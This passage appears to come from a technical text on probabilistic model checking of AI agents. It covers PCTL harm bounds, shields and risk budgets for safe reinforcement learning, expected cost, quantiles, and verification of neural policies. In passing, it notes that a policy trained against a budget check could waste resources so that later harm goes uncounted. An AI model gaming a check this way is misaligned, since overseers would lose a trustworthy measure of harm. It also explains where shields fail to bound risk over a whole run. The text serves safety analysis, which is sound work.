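filter(forall, P<=p [ F=n B ], A)
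```

where `F=n` means "exactly n steps from now". A lower limit needs a second formula with `P>=`. The filter covers every reachable state in which A is true, whenever the run gets there. To check a single moment t₀, the modeller can write P≥1 [ F=t₀ (A → P≤p [ F=n B ]) ].

The template can also be read as a conditional probability, the fraction of runs with A true at t₀ in which B is true at t₁. This averages over the states that satisfy A, so a common safe state can outweigh a rare dangerous one. Let A be "not in harm", B be "harm", t₀ = 3 and t₁ = 6. Under "cautious, repair", the conditional probability is 0.000033, but the probability of B from the worst state that satisfies A is 0.011. A bound of 0.001 therefore passes on the conditional reading but fails on the state-by-state reading. Dalrymple describes these statements as typically "universally quantified", which fits the state-by-state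 reading better.

### Extending a bound to longer runs

A bound that holds in every non-harm state also limits harm over longer periods. Suppose that from every reachable non-harm state, the probability of harm within T steps is at most p. Then the probability of harm within kT steps is at most

1 − (1 − p)^k.

To prove this, we divide the run into windows of T steps and let uₖ be the probability that the run is still unharmed after k windows. An unharmed run is then in some reachable non-harm state, and from any such state the probability of staying unharmed through the next window is at least 1 − p, however the run got there. So uₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − p)uₖ, and since u₀ = 1, uₖ ≥ (1 − p)^k. The argument also works on an MDP if the bound holds for every policy, because the way a policy continues after the first window is itself a policy.

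A bound from the initial state can't be extended like this. The machine that does nothing for T steps and causes harm at step T + 1 satisfies P≤0 [ F≤T harm ] at the start, yet harm within 2T steps is certain. Checking every reachable state rules this machine out, because the state it occupies at step T leads to harm one step later. The equipment has a milder version of the problem. Under "fast, continue", the probability of harm from normal within three steps is 0.00289. Extending a bound of 0.003 over five three-step windows would give 0.015, but the true probability of harm within 15 steps is 0.067.

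However, the guarantee is very loose. "Cautious, repair" meets p = 0.02 in both non-harm states, so the theorem limits the probability of harm within ten windows, or 30 steps, to 0.18. The true probability starting from the normal state is about 0.0003. Lowering p to 0.011, almost the smallest value that passes, reduces the bound only to 0.10. The bound is loose because it must cover a run that begins every window in the degraded state, whereas the equipment spends about one step in a thousand there.

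### Nested formulas

One dangerous state is enough to make an all-states bound fail, even if runs almost never enter it. A nested formula, like the earlier one for near misses, can tolerate such a state:

P≤q [ F≤H P>p [ F≤T harm ] ]

On a Markov chain, this means that a run has probability at most q of entering, within H steps, a state whose T-step harm risk exceeds p. For example, with p = 0.001, T = 3 and H = 30 under "cautious, repair", only the degraded and harm states have a risk above p. A run enters one of them within 30 steps with probability 1 − 0.999³⁰, or 0.0296, so the formula is true for q = 0.03.

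This figure also helps bound the probability of harm over 30 steps. Normal equipment can't do harm without degrading first, and degraded equipment has a harm probability of 0.0113 over 30 steps. Multiplying 0.0296 by 0.0113 gives an upper bound of 0.00033, close to the true value and far below the 0.18 from the window theorem.

Nested formulas can express things that no formula with a single layer of P can. Suppose two machines look normal at first and then do harm at step 2 with probability one half. In the first, step 1 leads with equal probability to a safe state or to a doomed state, where harm is certain to follow, and both states carry the same labels. In the second, step 1 always leads to the same state, from which harm follows with probability one half. The truth of a formula without nesting depends only on the probabilities of label sequences, which are identical for the two machines.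 But P≤0.1 [ F≤1 P>0.6 [ F≤1 harm ] ] is false for the first machine and true for the second. The difference matters to an operator because a good enough sensor could give warning of the doomed state one step before the accident.

### Nested operators on an MDP

On an MDP, each P operator has its own worst policy, and this can make a nested formula much weaker than it looks. Consider the equipment with all four actions available:

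```
P<=0.01 [ F<=3 P>0.02 [ F<=3 "harm" ] ]
```

The inner operator has a lower bound, so it is true in a state only if every policy gives a harm probability above 0.02 from that state. In the degraded state, a policy that repairs lowers this probability to 0.011, so the degraded state doesn't count as risky. The only state left to avoid is harm itself, which a run enters within three steps with probability at most 0.00289, so the formula holds.

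Yet the same formula is false on the Markov chain induced by "fast, continue", where degraded equipment has a harm probability of 0.271 and the chance of entering the degraded state within three steps is 0.0297. The check on the MDP combined the highest probability of entering the degraded state under any policy with the lowest probability of harm from that state under any policy.

To count a state as risky if any policy exceeds the inner bound, the modeller has to negate an upper bound:

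```
P<=0.01 [ F<=3 !(P<=0.02 [ F<=3 "harm" ]) ]
```

This formula fails, with a maximum of 0.0297. Stating both layers as safety requirements has the same effect and is easier to get right:

P≥0.99 [ G≤3 P≥0.98 [ G≤3 ¬harm ] ]

Both operators now use the policy that is worst for safety.

### Safe-PCTL and finite evidence

Requirements of this positive kind form a fragment of PCTL called safe-PCTL. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) defines a safety property of a Markov chain as one whose violation always shows up within some finite number of steps. A bound P≤p [ F harm ] is a safety property because, if the probability exceeds p, some finite list of harmful runs has a total probability above p. A developer can inspect that list. For "fast, continue" and the bound P≤0.001 [ F≤3 harm ], two of the three routes to harm are enough to show a violation, since 0.001 + 0.00099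 is above 0.001.

A finite list of runs may not be enough to prove that a system violates a strict bound. Katoen and colleagues give the example of a system that, at each step, reaches a target with probability 0.4, enters a dead end with probability 0.4, and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually reaches the target with probability exactly 0.5, which violates a bound of "less than 0.5". But the probability of reaching it within any finite number of steps is below 0.5, so no finite list of runs proves the violation. A horizon of T steps removes this problem, because the first T steps determine whether the bound holds, strict or not.

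The core of safe-PCTL has this grammar:

Φ ::= a | ¬a | Φ ∧ Φ | Φ ∨ Φ | P≥q [ ψ ]

ψ ::= X Φ | Φ W Φ

The "weak until" formula Φ₁ W Φ₂ means that Φ₁ stays true until Φ₂ becomes true, or forever if Φ₂ never does. "Globally ¬harm" is therefore ¬harm W false. Katoen and colleagues also allow upper bounds on until formulas whose parts have safe negations. They prove that every formula in the fragment is a safety property, and that every safety property that PCTL can express without strict bounds has an equivalent in the fragment.

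### One policy for the whole formula

A developer building a safe agent needs one policy that satisfies the whole nested formula. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a method for a smaller fragment, Continuing PCTL (CPCTL). CPCTL drops X and "or" and allows weak until only in the form Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂), so Φ₁ must stay true up to and including the first state where Φ₂ is true. It keeps nesting, and the paper proves that some CPCTL formulas have no equivalent without nesting.

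Their algorithm extends the backward recursion. For each state, it stores combinations of probabilities that a single policy can achieve for all parts of the formula at once, because improving one part may worsen another. It finds a suitable policy whenever some policy can satisfy the formula with every threshold raised slightly.

The policy with the least harm may fail a nested formula. Here is a simplified version of an example by Ohlmann and colleagues, with the same probabilities. An agent can choose between two plans:

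- The gradual plan leads half the time to a state where a coin toss decides between harm and safety, and otherwise straight to safety.
- The abrupt plan does harm at once with probability 1/3 and is otherwise safe for good.

A plan meets the requirement if, with probability at least 7/12, its run never enters a state from which the chance of avoiding harm is below 7/12. The gradual plan does harm in only a quarter of runs, but it fails because half of its runs enter the coin-toss state. The abrupt plan does harm in a third of runs, but it passes because two-thirds of its runs never enter such a state.

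The same thing happened in their test on a 7 × 7 grid with slippery ground. The policy that best satisfied the nested formula took the right-hand corridor, which had a lower chance of entering high-risk squares than the left-hand corridor but a higher average risk of reaching the unsafe edge. A nested formula should therefore supplement a plain harm bound rather than replace it.

Neither fragment includes step-bounded operators. Ohlmann and colleagues cite a proof that adding them to PCTL makes the search for a policy undecidable when policies may use randomness and the whole history. This result depends on formulas that also contain operators without a horizon. If every operator has a horizon, only finitely many steps matter, so a program can in principle solve the problem.

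### Look-ahead shields

A look-ahead shield, as described earlier, blocks an action whose T-step risk exceeds a threshold even if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by the outcome of this check:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safe | every action is within the threshold |
| Critical | some actions are within it |
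| Dangerous | no action is within it, but no harm has occurred |
| Unsafe | harm has occurred |

With T = 3 and a threshold of 0.02, normal equipment is safe. Degraded equipment is critical, because the risk is 0.011 for "repair" and 0.11 for "continue".

Rieder and colleagues use these categories to explain a shield's decisions. For a simulated car on a three-lane highway, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries, but a decision tree with 57 nodes could classify every state. To justify blocking an action, their program lists likely runs that lead to harm until their total probability exceeds the threshold. Safety properties guarantee this kind of finite evidence. On a slippery grid with a threshold of 0.075, for example, they explained a blocked move north with runs whose total probability was 0.08.

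Some shields use a relative threshold, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces to work from 2020. In its example, the safest policy has a 10 per cent risk, and a factor of one half makes actions with a 20 per cent risk acceptable. A relative threshold always leaves at least one action available, since the safest action always passes. But it allows more risk as the situation gets worse. If the safest action had a 40 per cent risk, the same factor would allow 80 per cent.

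In experiments by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent learned to cross slippery ground beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both kept accidents few and let the agent earn high rewards early in training. Without a shield, the agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second environment, the agent had to avoid capture by a patrolling adversary, and the shield used a threshold of zero against the adversary's worst-case behaviour. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture reliably.

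### Why passing every check does not bound the whole run

In the earlier equipment example, the shielded agent's harm probability was only slightly above the shield's threshold, but it can be much higher. Suppose an agent can wait, which is harmless, or gamble, which does harm with probability 0.02 and otherwise returns the agent to the same choice. A shield with a threshold of 0.02 allows the gamble, because the agent could wait forever afterwards. The shield makes the same calculation at every later step, so it allows the gamble each time. After 30 gambles the probability of harm is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 0.45.

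The window theorem doesn't apply here because its premise is false. With a three-step window, an agent that always gambles has a harm probability of 0.059, well above 0.02. The shield guarantees only that each step does harm with probability at most 0.02, and it can't guarantee even that in a model with dangerous states. According to *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields keep the computation tractable by ignoring the risk a run has already taken, and a run may still reach a state where the guarantee doesn't hold.

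A shield that ignores the past also can't be both safe and as permissive as possible. Suppose an agent meets two shortcuts in a row, each with a harm probability of 0.01, and the bound for the whole run is 0.015. The agent can safely take either shortcut but not both. To be safe, the shield has to block one of them in every run, which stops some agents that would have taken only that one and stayed within the bound. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that probabilistic shields can't in general guarantee both safety and permissiveness as strongly as shields with a bound of zero do. They also construct new shields that keep the safety guarantee.

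Another remedy is to give the run a risk budget. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sets a separate threshold εₜ for each step t and hands control to a backup policy whenever the risk of the agent's action exceeds it. Under their theorem, the probability of harm over the whole run is at most ε if the thresholds add up to at most ε and the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε.

These conditions are not quite sufficient. Suppose ε is 0.01 and there are two steps, each with a threshold of 0.005. At the first step, every action, including the backup's, causes harm with probability 0.009, so the shield switches control to the backup. At the second step, the backup would be harmless, but the agent picks an action with a risk of 0.0049, which the shield allows. The total probability of harm is 0.009 + 0.991 × 0.0049, or about 0.0139, which exceeds ε.

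The result becomes correct if the backup's initial risk and all the thresholds add up to at most ε. Every harmful run either has a last step t at which the shield let the agent's action through, or follows the backup throughout. For each t, the backup is in control after that step, so the harmful runs with that last step have a total probability of at most εₜ. The harmful runs that follow the backup throughout have a total probability of at most its initial risk.

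Dividing the budget evenly is simple, but Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that it is usually too cautious. For the equipment, a budget of 0.02 over 1,000 steps allows 0.00002 per step. Even the safest policy has a risk of 0.011 over the full run, so if the look-ahead extends to the end of the run, the backup would make every decision until the last two steps. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest deducting only the risk of immediate harm at each step and carrying the rest of the budget forward.

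Goodall and Belardinelli compared their *RECREG* shield with ProbShield, an earlier method that divides the remaining risk among the possible next states. Both methods used the exact transition probabilities. The agent earned higher rewards with the *RECREG* shield in all four small environments, because ProbShield gives it a much larger set of actions to learn. The *RECREG* shield's measured safety was at least 0.997 in three environments. In the fourth it was 0.951 against a target of 0.96, which they attribute to measurement error.

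## Expected cost, resource budgets and quantiles

The formula P≤p [ F≤T harm ] counts each run as harmed or unharmed, regardless of how bad the harm is or how often it recurs. Other formulas give each harm a size, add up damage along a run, or measure exposure in units of work instead of steps. A related query finds the longest horizon at which the harm probability stays at or below p.

### Expected cost within a horizon

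To work with averages, the modeller attaches numbers to states or actions. PRISM and Storm call these numbers rewards, even when they stand for losses. The formula

R≤c [ C≤T ]

means that the total over the first T steps is at most c on average (C stands for "cumulative"). On an MDP, this upper limit has to hold for every policy, as with the P operator. The queries R=? and Rmax=? return the number itself.

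The calculation is another backward recursion. Let vₖ(s) be the average loss over the next k steps from state s, with v₀(s) = 0. Then

vₖ₊₁(s) = cost(s) + Σ P(s, s′) · vₖ(s′), with the sum running over all states s′.

On an MDP, the program takes the maximum over the available actions. The expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses at each step, so the recursion doesn't need to record how much a run has already lost. It takes about as much work as computing a harm probability.

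Which of two policies is acceptable can depend on whether the limit is on the average or on a probability. Suppose policy A loses 1 unit with probability 0.5, and policy B loses 1,000 units with probability 0.0004.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of losing 1,000 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Average at most 0.45 | fails | passes |
| Chance of losing 1,000 at most 0.0001 | passes | fails |

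Choosing between A and B at random doesn't satisfy both limits either, because the limit on the average requires choosing B at least half the time, and the limit on the large loss allows choosing it at most a quarter of the time.

The disagreement also depends on what counts as harm. If any loss counts, A's harm probability is 0.5 and B's is 0.0004, so B is also the better choice under a probability limit. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives an everyday example of the same conflict. Someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus, even if the bus is faster on average.

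Markov's inequality connects the two kinds of limit. If losses are never negative, then

P(loss ≥ c) ≤ average loss / c.

This holds because runs that lose at least c add at least c times their probability to the average, and the other runs can't lower it. For B, the bound equals the true probability, 0.4/1,000 = 0.0004. For A, the bound is 0.0005, although the true probability is 0. A developer who knew only the average loss could guarantee the limit of 0.0001 only if that average were at most 0.1, so this test would reject A as well as B.

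### When an average equals a harm probability

If each harm counts as 1 unit of loss, the expected loss is the expected number of harms. This is at least as large as the probability of harm, because a run with three harms counts three times in the expectation but only once in the probability. The two are equal exactly when no run can have more than one harm within the horizon. A machine that causes harm with probability 0.001 at every step, and keeps running after each harm, causes one harm on average over 1,000 steps, but the probability that it causes at least one is 0.63.

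Making harm absorbing rules out repeated accidents, but the modeller still has to charge for each harm only once. Here are two ways of attaching costs to the chain for "fast, continue":

```
rewards "entry"
  s=1 : 0.1;   // chance that harm follows at the next step
endrewards

rewards "inharm"
  s=2 : 1;     // charged for every step spent in harm
endrewards
```

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| `P=? [ F<=4 "harm" ]` | 0.0055711 |
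| `R{"entry"}=? [ C<=4 ]` | 0.0055711 |
| `R{"inharm"}=? [ I=4 ]` | 0.0055711 |
| `R{"inharm"}=? [ C<=4 ]` | 0.00389 |

The third query uses I=4, which gives the average cost at exactly step 4, and it works because harm is absorbing. The last query gives the average number of steps, from 0 to 3, that a run spends in harm. Over 100 steps it returns 30.7, while the harm probability is 0.59.

In both tools, R=? [ F "finished" ] gives the average cost accumulated until a task finishes, but PRISM returns infinity if there is any chance that the task never finishes. For example, a repair that starts from degraded equipment ends in harm with probability 1/91, so the query for the average number of repair attempts returns infinity. The modeller can get the true average, about 1.1, by making harm a second way for the task to end.

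### Budgets in place of a horizon

Steps and hours measure exposure poorly if systems do different amounts of work in the same time. A reward-bounded formula replaces the horizon with a budget of energy, money or actions of one kind. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) defines the reward-bounded until operator like the step-bounded one, except that the rewards earned before reaching the target must total at most r. A step bound is the special case in which every step earns 1.

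Suppose fast work on the equipment makes 10 parts per step, cautious work makes one, and degraded equipment makes none. The probability of reaching harm before making more than 1,000 parts is then very different from the probability of reaching harm within 1,000 steps.

| Policy | Harm within 1,000 steps | Harm within 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| cautious, repair | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| fast, repair | 0.10 | 0.011 |

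Fast work is ten times as likely as cautious work to degrade the equipment at each step, but it needs a tenth as many steps to make the same number of parts. Working cautiously therefore doesn't reduce the risk for an operator who has to fill an order for 1,000 parts, but it does for one who has to keep the machine running for 1,000 steps.

The recursion now keeps track of the budget that remains. Let x_b(s) be the probability of reaching harm from state s with b units left. Harm states have the value 1. In any other state, the value is 0 if the budget can't cover the cost of the next step, and otherwise

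x_b(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x_{b−cost(s)}(s′), with the sum running over all states s′.

Zero-cost steps complicate this because the same budget appears on both sides of the equation. A repair makes no parts, so x_b(degraded) depends partly on itself, and the program has to solve an equation instead of looking up earlier values. In a Markov chain, the program can also remove zero-cost steps in advance. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (2016) proves that a program can quickly build a chain with the same distribution of total cost, in which zero-cost steps lead only to the target. For "fast, repair", the shortened chain has a single working state, from which each batch of 10 parts leads to harm with probability 0.01/91.

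### Limits on accumulated damage

The same method can add up harm itself. Suppose an agent makes ten payments, each of which loses 1 unit with probability 0.1, and the developer wants to limit the chance of losing more than 3 units. A counter in the model records the running total:

```
dtmc

module payments
  lost : [0..4] init 0;   // 4 means "more than 3"
  [] true -> 0.9 : true + 0.1 : (lost'=min(lost+1,4));
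endmodule
```

The query `P=? [ F<=10 lost>3 ]` returns 0.0128. The harm state is now lost=4, and smaller losses no longer end the run. The average loss is 1 unit, so Markov's inequality gives only an upper bound of 0.25 on the chance of losing at least 4 units.

It would be wrong here to assign each payment its average loss of 0.1, as the "entry" reward did for each degraded step. Every run would then lose exactly 1 unit, and the computed probability of losing more than 3 would be zero. Averaging the loss preserves the expected total but removes the rare bad runs that the limit is meant to catch.

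A policy can also use the running total. This example reverses one by Haase and Kiefer, so that the agent tries to exceed a limit of 5 units instead of staying within it. The first step costs 1 or 3, with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a fixed cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 6 or 1, again with equal probability.

| Policy | Chance of exceeding 5 |
|---|---|
| always take the fixed cost | 0.5 |
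| always gamble | 0.5 |
| gamble after a cost of 1, take the fixed cost after 3 | 0.75 |
| take the fixed cost after 1, gamble after 3 | 0.25 |

A check that considered only policies that don't use the running total would find a maximum of 0.5 and accept a bound of 0.6, which the third policy violates. Once the total is part of the state, the ordinary recursion with a maximum also covers policies that use it.

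### Why running totals are expensive

Each state of the enlarged model pairs an original state with the amount accumulated so far. All totals above the limit B can share one value, so the enlarged model has at most B + 2 copies of each original state. With a limit of 1,000, the Orchard game's 22,469 states become about 22.5 million. A second running total with the same limit would multiply this by roughly another thousand, to about 22.6 billion.

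The running time is roughly proportional to the limit, so each extra digit in the limit multiplies the running time by about ten. Haase and Kiefer proved that for MDPs, if the condition can combine several limits on the total, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the model's description. They left open whether the problem is as hard with a single limit. For Markov chains, they showed that an algorithm needs only polynomial memory, which doesn't guarantee a reasonable running time.

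Developers can reduce the computation by choosing coarser units. Counting losses in thousands of dollars instead of single dollars makes the model about a thousand times smaller. They then have to round each loss up to keep the result a safe upper bound, which can greatly overstate the damage when most losses are small.

A program can also save memory by solving the copies one at a time. Since costs are never negative, the values with b units left depend only on values with b or fewer. In *Energy-Utility Quantiles*, Baier, Daum and colleagues (2015) work upwards from a budget of zero, reusing the values already computed. If no single step costs more than 10 units, the program needs to keep only the last ten sets of values.

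Storm has built-in code for this approach, but support in PRISM is less direct. Klein, Baier and colleagues noted in *Advances in Symbolic Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM* (2016) that the standard version could compute average costs and step-bounded probabilities but had no algorithm for reachability under a cost limit. They added one in their own extension. The PRISM manual's chapter on properties still describes no such operator. A counter written into the model works in either tool. With such a counter, the query for the parts example would be `P=? [ F ("harm" & parts<=1000) ]`.

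### Quantiles: the longest horizon within a bound

A harm threshold fixes T and p and asks whether the system passes. A quantile query fixes only p and asks for the largest T that passes:

max { T : P≤p [ F≤T harm ] is true }.

Under "fast, continue", the harm probability is 0.00289 at three steps and 0.00557 at four, so the longest horizon that stays within p = 0.003 is three steps. Three steps is also the limit if every policy must stay within p, because "fast, continue" has the highest harm probability at every horizon.

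Ummels and Baier allow the limit in their definition of the quantile to be any real number, which gives 4. A limit of 3.9 steps permits the same runs as a limit of 3, so the passing values extend up to 4 but don't include it. Baier and colleagues use whole numbers, which gives 3. Someone who took the 4 as a permitted number of steps would accept a harm probability almost twice the bound p.

The horizon can be a budget too. With p = 0.001, the two policies that always repair compare as follows:

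| Policy | Longest run in steps | Most parts made |
|---|---|---|
| cautious, repair | 92 | 91 |
| fast, repair | 10 | 90 |

To find a quantile, the program must first check whether the probability of harm without any horizon exceeds p. If it doesn't, the quantile is infinite and a search would never end. If it does, the program computes the harm probability for horizons 0, 1, 2 and so on until the result exceeds p. Ummels and Baier prove a limit on how far this search has to go. For "fast, continue" the limit is 20,000 steps, although the search stops at the fourth. The limit grows exponentially with the number of states, and twelve non-harm states with similar probabilities would raise it to about 10²⁵.

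The case p = 0, finding how long harm remains impossible, is much easier. The answer depends on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. Ummels and Baier solve this case in polynomial time with a method related to finding shortest paths. For the equipment, the answer is 1 step because the shortest route to harm takes 2.

A PRISM user can read a step quantile off the harm-against-horizon curve. Storm has a separate quantile formula, but according to a warning in Storm's code, the search may not end unless the probability bound uses > or ≤. For example, a system might eventually do harm with probability exactly 0.5, but with a lower probability within any finite horizon. The bound "less than 0.5" then holds for every finite horizon but not without a horizon, so a search for the first horizon at which it fails would never end. The bound "at most 0.5" also holds without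 a horizon, so Storm can return infinity immediately. If the user has asked for guaranteed precision and the range of possible values for the computed probability includes the bound, Storm starts again with a tolerance ten times smaller.

Quantiles can be extremely sensitive to the threshold p when the harm probability levels off as the horizon grows. For a single repair of degraded equipment, the probability of harm is 0.01 within one step and 0.0109 within two, and it never exceeds about 0.01099. The longest permitted horizon is therefore one step when p = 0.0105 and infinite when p = 0.011.

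### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in the worst runs, such as the worst one in a thousand. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) applies it to MDPs. For policies A and B it gives:

| Runs included | Average loss under A | Average loss under B |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| worst half | 1 | 0.8 |
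| worst 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 400 |
| worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

B looks better until the share of runs falls below 40 per cent, and then A looks better. A limit on this measure also limits the probability of a large loss. If the worst one in 10,000 runs lose at most c on average, the chance of losing more than c is at most 0.0001. If the chance were higher, all of those runs would lose more than c, so their average loss would exceed c.

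Neither the PRISM manual's property chapter nor Storm's page on properties lists an operator for conditional value-at-risk. For a single Markov chain, a developer can add a counter large enough to hold every possible total loss, run `P=? [ F=T lost=k ]` for each k, and calculate conditional value-at-risk from the resulting distribution. On an MDP, the worst policy may depend on the running total, so searching for it takes as much computation as it does for a limit on accumulated damage.

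### Matching the formula to the harm

A probability threshold suits harm that nobody can undo or compensate for, such as a death or the release of a dangerous pathogen. It doesn't require putting a number on how bad the harm is, and reducing everyday losses can't make up for exceeding it. However, it ignores everything except whether the harm occurs, so a policy that loses 999 units on every run satisfies any limit on the chance of losing at least 1,000. Setting separate thresholds for several levels of damage reduces this problem.

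Average cost is better suited to frequent losses that money can compensate for, such as mistaken refunds by a customer-service agent. It takes little computation, and averages can be added across any number of agents without knowing whether they fail independently. But the sum can hide the risk of one very large loss. Ten thousand copies of B lose 4,000 units in total on average. If they fail independently, several will probably lose 1,000 each. If a shared flaw makes them all fail together, the average is the same, but it comes from a 0.0004 chance of losing 10 million. Copies of one AI model are likely to share flaws, so an average alone is a poor basis for approving a large deployment.

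A limit on the running total is the natural choice for harm that builds up, such as leaked personal records or exposure to a toxic substance. The larger model is often worth using here despite its size, because a single harm label or an average can't express "no more than this much in all". The limit can be difficult to choose if the damage has no clear safe level.

Budgets are useful when risk is more closely related to resource use than to elapsed time. However, a policy trained to pass a budget check could waste a resource, such as energy, until the budget ran out, and any later harm wouldn't count. This is similar to delaying harm until after a time horizon, and the modeller can reduce the problem by counting finished work instead of resources used.

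Quantiles help an operator who has already accepted a risk bound and needs to know how often to inspect or reset the system. An answer of 92 steps is easier to act on than confirmation that the bound holds at 50 steps. But the interval is safe to repeat only if each inspection returns the system to the state the calculation started from, and even then the risks of successive intervals add up.

Conditional value-at-risk is most useful when the worst losses vary widely in size, as with a trading agent. It distinguishes a rare loss of 1,000 from an equally rare loss of a million, whereas a threshold at 1,000 does not. But it depends heavily on the probabilities of rare events, which are usually the least certain numbers in the model. If the true chance of B's large loss were 0.0008 instead of 0.0004, its average loss in the worst one in a thousand runs would double from 400 to 800.

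## Checking trained neural policies and language models

The policies in the equipment example are short rules, such as "work fast, and repair when degraded". A trained AI system's policy is instead encoded in the weights of a neural network. A model checker can't read the action directly from the weights, but it can run the network and record the action the network outputs.

### Querying the network in every reachable state

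Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) automated this in *COOL-MC*, a tool that connects trained networks to Storm. The user supplies the network, an MDP in PRISM's language and a formula. COOL-MC then takes four steps:

1. Feed the variables of the initial state to the network and note the action it picks.
2. Look up that action in the MDP, and add every state it can lead to, with the probabilities.
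3. Do the same in each new state until no more appear.
4. Pass the resulting Markov chain to Storm.

Suppose a network controls the equipment. It picks "fast" in the normal state, which adds the degraded state to the chain, and "repair" in the degraded state, which adds the harm state. Two runs of the network are enough to build the induced chain for "fast, repair", in which the probability of harm within three steps is 0.000208.

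COOL-MC uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works with any architecture. The result holds only for that network, so a developer who trains it further has to rebuild the chain. If the network randomises, each transition probability in the chain is an average over the network's actions, weighted by their probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) covers this case. As with any policy, a network's memory has to be part of the state.

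Gross and colleagues checked networks on small games and simulations:

| Task | Quantity | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | chance of ever falling into the water | 17 | 14 | 0.18 |
| Taxi | chance of ever running out of fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 0 |
| Smart grid | chance of a blackout within 1,000 steps | 271 | 40 | 0.02 |
| James Bond (Atari) | chance that the game ends within 15 steps | 172,032 | 159,744 | 0.23 |
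| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | average steps until a collision | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 471 |

The chain can be much smaller than the MDP, because a good taxi policy never enters most states. In the collision task, the reduction was in transitions instead. The full MDP had 119 million transitions and exhausted Storm's memory on a laptop, while the chain had 29 million and could be checked. Building that chain, which includes running the network in every state, took 52 minutes, and checking it took under four minutes. On a 12 × 12 grid, with three million states in the chain, the check failed.

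The smart-grid result most resembles a harm threshold, but it represents a real power cut only crudely. Consumption in the model never exceeds four units. None of the model's variables represents time, so 1,000 steps would cover about 17 hours if the controller acted once a minute, or about six weeks if it acted once an hour.

A result can also look alarming when the network is doing as well as possible. On the frozen lake, the ice sends the agent in an unintended direction two times out of three. In the later study of networks written by language models, Gross used Storm to compute that the best chance of reaching the goal under any policy is 0.822. The trained network's 0.18 chance of falling in is therefore about the minimum.

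### Accuracy in single states

That later study also shows why testing a network state by state can mislead. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each wrote three networks for each of three tasks. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability on the first attempt, in models of 17 to 14,551 states. Two of the taxi networks did so even though they chose an optimal action in only 39 per cent of states, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result.

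The reverse happened with the fuel-reserve requirement described earlier. One network satisfied it with probability 1 while choosing optimal actions in only 37.9 per cent of states. The language model then corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, which raised that share to 98.4 per cent but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. A few wrong actions are enough to make a policy fail if every run passes through them. When Gross's program reported the failed check, the language model repaired the network in one round.

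None of the formulas in that study has a horizon. The taxi results cover the whole run up to the last job, however long the jobs take.

### A check on treatment decisions

The COOL-MC study most closely tied to real harm is probably *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026). Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that kills many hospital patients. The study used a model that other researchers had estimated from about 17,000 intensive-care records. Nearly all of the model's 717 states are clusters of similar patient conditions. Each of its 25 actions pairs one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure.

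A patient dies with probability 0.1249 under the trained network. Storm's search over all policies gave a minimum of 0.1249 and a maximum of 0.367, so no policy in the model has a lower probability of death than the network. A regulator who set the bound at 0.1 would therefore reject every possible policy. A harm bound is hard to interpret without knowing this minimum when an AI system works with people who are already in danger.

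The formula, P=? [ F died ], contains no horizon, but the label `died` covers only 90 days. A patient who is alive after 90 days counts as a survivor, so a death on day 91 isn't counted as `died`.

In further tests, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours influenced the network's choice more than any other input in 93.4 per cent of states. Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That strategy is optimal in the model but might fail with real patients. The age of the records, which date from 2001 to 2012, is another reason for caution, and the researchers who published the model warn against using it to guide treatment.

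### Boxes of states for continuous control

Positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, so no program can query a network in every state. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduces an algorithm called MOSAIC that avoids the need to. The paper's networks balance a pole, either on a fixed pivot (pendulum) or on a moving cart (cartpole). The only randomness is a fault that makes each action execute twice with probability 0.2.

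From one exact starting position, seven steps allow only 2⁷ = 128 patterns of faults, which a program can work through one by one. A guarantee for a whole region of starting positions has to cover infinitely many such calculations. MOSAIC therefore groups states into boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and processes each box as follows:

- It computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box. If they show that the network picks the same action everywhere in the box, the box is settled. Otherwise MOSAIC cuts it in half and tries again.
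- For each piece, and for each outcome of the fault, it computes a new box large enough to contain every state that could follow.
- If a box contains even one failure state, it counts the whole box as failed.

This gives a finite MDP whose choices represent ignorance about which piece of the box the real state is in, rather than choices by the AI, whose network is fixed. Bacci and Parker prove that the maximum probability of failure within k steps in this MDP is at least the true probability from every state in the starting box. This follows from the same induction as the earlier bound over policies, with the pieces of a box in place of actions.

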